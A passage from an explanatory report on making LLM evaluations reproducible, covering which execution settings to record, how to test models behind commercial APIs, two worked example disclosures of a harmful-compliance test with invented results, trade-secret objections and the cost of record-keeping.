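3. **Scoring:** the raw answers, the label for each one, and the version of the scoring rule. Verma scored one stored set of Qwen3-8B answers with three rules for finding the final number, and the accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.
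4. **Claim review:** what the evidence supports, including any differences between the systems in a comparison.

Numeric noise arises in the execution stage, which has the longest list of fields. The table explains the main ones.

| Field | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Engine and version | The engine sets the default settings and the kernels. |
| GPU type and count, driver and CUDA version | These help determine which kernels run and in what order they add. |
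| Attention kernels | Verma switched them within one engine and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts. |
| Number format and quantization | These determine how coarse the rounding is. |
| Cache state | Reusing stored results from an earlier prompt can change the text. |
| Batch policy and request order | These decide which requests run together, and so how the sums are rounded. |
| Temperature and seeds | These determine how often near-ties matter and whether anyone can repeat the random draws. |
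| Output limit and stop rules | Raising the limit from 8 to 1,024 tokens lifted Qwen3-8B from 0.08% to 93.18% on GSM8K. |

Verma calls the seed "necessary but insufficient" for exact replay and warns that a label such as "continuous batching" doesn't identify which batches occurred. For exact replay, he therefore wants a larger package with the arrival time of every request, the contents of each batch, the cache history and an image of the software environment.

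That list is long because he assumes ordinary kernels. With a working batch-invariant mode, an evaluator can leave out the batch and arrival records, which is an underrated advantage of deterministic inference. But the mode has to work for the model being evaluated, and it did not work for Gemma 3 4B.

Verma also suggests rejecting any run whose record names a version that can change, such as "main", the usual name for the latest copy of a model's files. His book is one author's proposal, and it describes the record but doesn't include software to produce it.

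### Testing through a commercial interface

An evaluator who can only send requests to a company's server can't fill in most of the execution fields, but can still record what the service shows:

- **Provider and dates.** In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group names bugs and instabilities at providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models.
- **Version identifiers.** The software vendor Future AGI advises requesting a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of "gpt-4o", and saving OpenAI's "system_fingerprint", a code for the backend version. If the code changes during a test, the evaluator knows to check for a shift in the scores. An unchanged code doesn't reveal how busy the server was, so it can't rule out numeric noise.
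- **Settings.** This includes any that the provider rejected or appeared to ignore.
- **Repeated calls to a fixed set of prompts.** These can reveal a change that the provider hasn't announced.

Providers don't generally promise that a seed will reproduce an answer. Future AGI says seed support outside OpenAI varies by model and software library, and it offers its advice only as a way to limit variation. Evaluators can check whether a provider uses the seed by sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 1 with the same seed, then 20 times with different seeds. If the same-seed answers aren't noticeably more alike, the provider is probably ignoring the seed.

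Suppose an evaluator sends a fixed set of 100 short-answer prompts twice on the first day, and 3 answers differ. A week later, the evaluator sends them again, and 15 answers differ from the first run. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the evaluator has good reason to suspect that something changed. The first-day calls should include busy and quiet hours, because otherwise ordinary changes in load could be mistaken for a new model. The evaluator still can't tell from this test whether the cause was a software update or a switch to cheaper hardware.

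The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This can catch a broken server. But if evaluators investigate only the results that disagree with the developer's, their final scores will tend to agree with the developer's, so they should disclose how many times they changed the setup and why.

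### Two disclosures for the same test

Suppose a company offers a chatbot based on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Its servers run vLLM in default mode, in BF16 and at temperature 0.7, and split requests evenly between H100 and L40S GPUs. Evaluators want to know how often the chatbot complies with harmful requests. Here is how they might describe a bitwise-deterministic test, with invented results:

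> The evaluators ran the model on one H100 with vLLM 0.28.0 in batch-invariant mode, using FlashAttention 3 kernels, BF16, temperature 0.7 and at most 2,048 new tokens. They sent 1,000 requests with five seeds each, and chose the seeds by a rule fixed before the test. The model complied in 100 of 5,000 answers, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.3% to 2.7%). The interval comes from resampling the requests, keeping the five answers to each request together, so it covers the choice of requests and the random draws, but no other type of GPU. Across the five seeds, 40 requests received both labels. A full rerun with a different batch size and request order gave identical logits and flipped no labels. To compare with the served path, the evaluators reran the same seeds in default mode on the H100, which flipped 36 labels, 20 toward compliance and 16 toward refusal. The compliance rate rose by 0.08 points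 (90% interval −0.12 to 0.28), within the margin of 0.5 points set before the test. The evaluators did not test the L40S.

The evaluators could instead have chosen a statistical design:

> All runs used the served path, the company's public service, which runs vLLM 0.28.0 in default mode with BF16. The company sent the same 1,000 requests ten times each, at temperature 0.7 with at most 2,048 new tokens and no fixed seeds. Five runs went to H100s and five to L40S GPUs, at different hours over five days. The model complied in 200 of 10,000 answers, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.4% to 2.6%), with a rate of 1.9% on the H100 and 2.1% on the L40S. The interval comes from resampling the requests, keeping the ten answers to each request together. Two types of GPU are too few to estimate how much scores vary between types. Any two runs disagreed on 19 requests on average, and 54 requests received both labels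 across the ten runs.

The two tests give the same rate with almost the same uncertainty, even though the second has twice as many answers, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of requests. They differ in what else a reader can learn:

| Question | Deterministic run | Statistical design |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone regenerate a particular harmful answer? | Yes, with the same GPU type and software | No, but they can read the saved answer |
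| Does the rate apply to users on the H100? | Yes, to within the 0.5-point margin | Yes |
| Does it apply to users on the L40S? | Unknown | Yes |
| How much does rounding contribute to the flips? | The 36 flips between modes come from rounding | Unknown, because random draws also cause flips |
| Will the rate be the same after an update? | Unknown | Unknown |

The flip counts are the easiest part to misread. The "no flips" result from the deterministic run describes the server, and publishing it alone would make the model sound consistent, when in fact 40 requests got a refusal with one seed and compliance with another. The statistical design found 54 mixed requests, but it made twice as many attempts per request, so this count does not mean that the public service is less consistent than the test server.

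The direction of the flips matters too. If all 36 flips between modes had gone toward compliance, the rate would have risen by 0.72 points, which is outside the margin. Kadadekar recommends reporting rare flips in one direction separately, so that an overall result of "no effect" doesn't hide them. Evaluators should also say who checked the labels, since automatic scorers can produce many false flips.

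The statistical design can't rule out a difference between the chips. The L40S rate is 0.2 points higher, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points. Ruling out a gap of half a point would take more runs on each chip.

### Trade secrets

Providers may object that their engine settings and number formats are trade secrets. A company that saves money by quantizing a model may not want competitors or customers to know. Some contracts go further and prohibit benchmarking. Stenstrom and colleagues had to withhold one provider's name for this reason, and they marked its result as the only one in their comparison that no outsider could reproduce even in principle.

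Their paper also contains a good reply. Companies in the closed division of MLPerf, a long-running speed benchmark for AI systems, report their hardware, engine, number format and batching configuration alongside their results. If they can disclose these details to advertise their speed, it's hard to see why they should keep them secret in a safety test. Secrecy also protects providers less than they might hope, at least for open-weight models, because tolerance replay can reveal signs of quantization from the outputs alone.

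Providers have a reasonable claim to keep custom kernels private, but evaluators rarely need the code. A statement that the service used BF16 without quantization and didn't change its engine during the test would answer most of a reader's questions. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. A provider could give the full configuration to a government institute and a short description to everyone else. If the provider refuses both, the evaluator can at least report the refusal.

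ISED's list of things to withhold covers dangerous test questions, methods for attacking models, and questions that could leak into training data, but not engines, number formats or batch settings. But if a jailbreak works once in 10,000 attempts, publishing the prompt, seed and configuration would let anyone with the weights get the harmful answer on the first try. Evaluators should restrict access to such seeds as they would to the prompt.

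### Cost

Evaluators can reasonably object that repeated runs take too much time and money, but that objection doesn't apply to record-keeping. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, partly attribute the lack of uncertainty estimates in benchmark studies to the time and cost of repeated experiments. Verma notes that documenting settings has a negligible effect on running time, while deterministic kernels or fixed batches can slow the server. Software can write most of the execution fields to a file when the test starts.

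The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. The effect sizes suggest an order. In Verma's tests, the output limit changed scores by up to 93 points and the scoring rule by 36. In Pape and colleagues' study, the choice of engine changed scores by up to 16.6 points. In BF16, greedy scores on a 500-question math test typically varied by about a point across chips and batch sizes. An evaluator with room for one paragraph should therefore report the output limit, scoring rule, engine and number format first.

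An evaluator can estimate the flip rate without repeating the whole test by rerunning a random sample of requests. If the evaluator reruns 300 and no label changes, the flip rate between the two runs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a test with 10,000 answers, this adds 3% to the computation.
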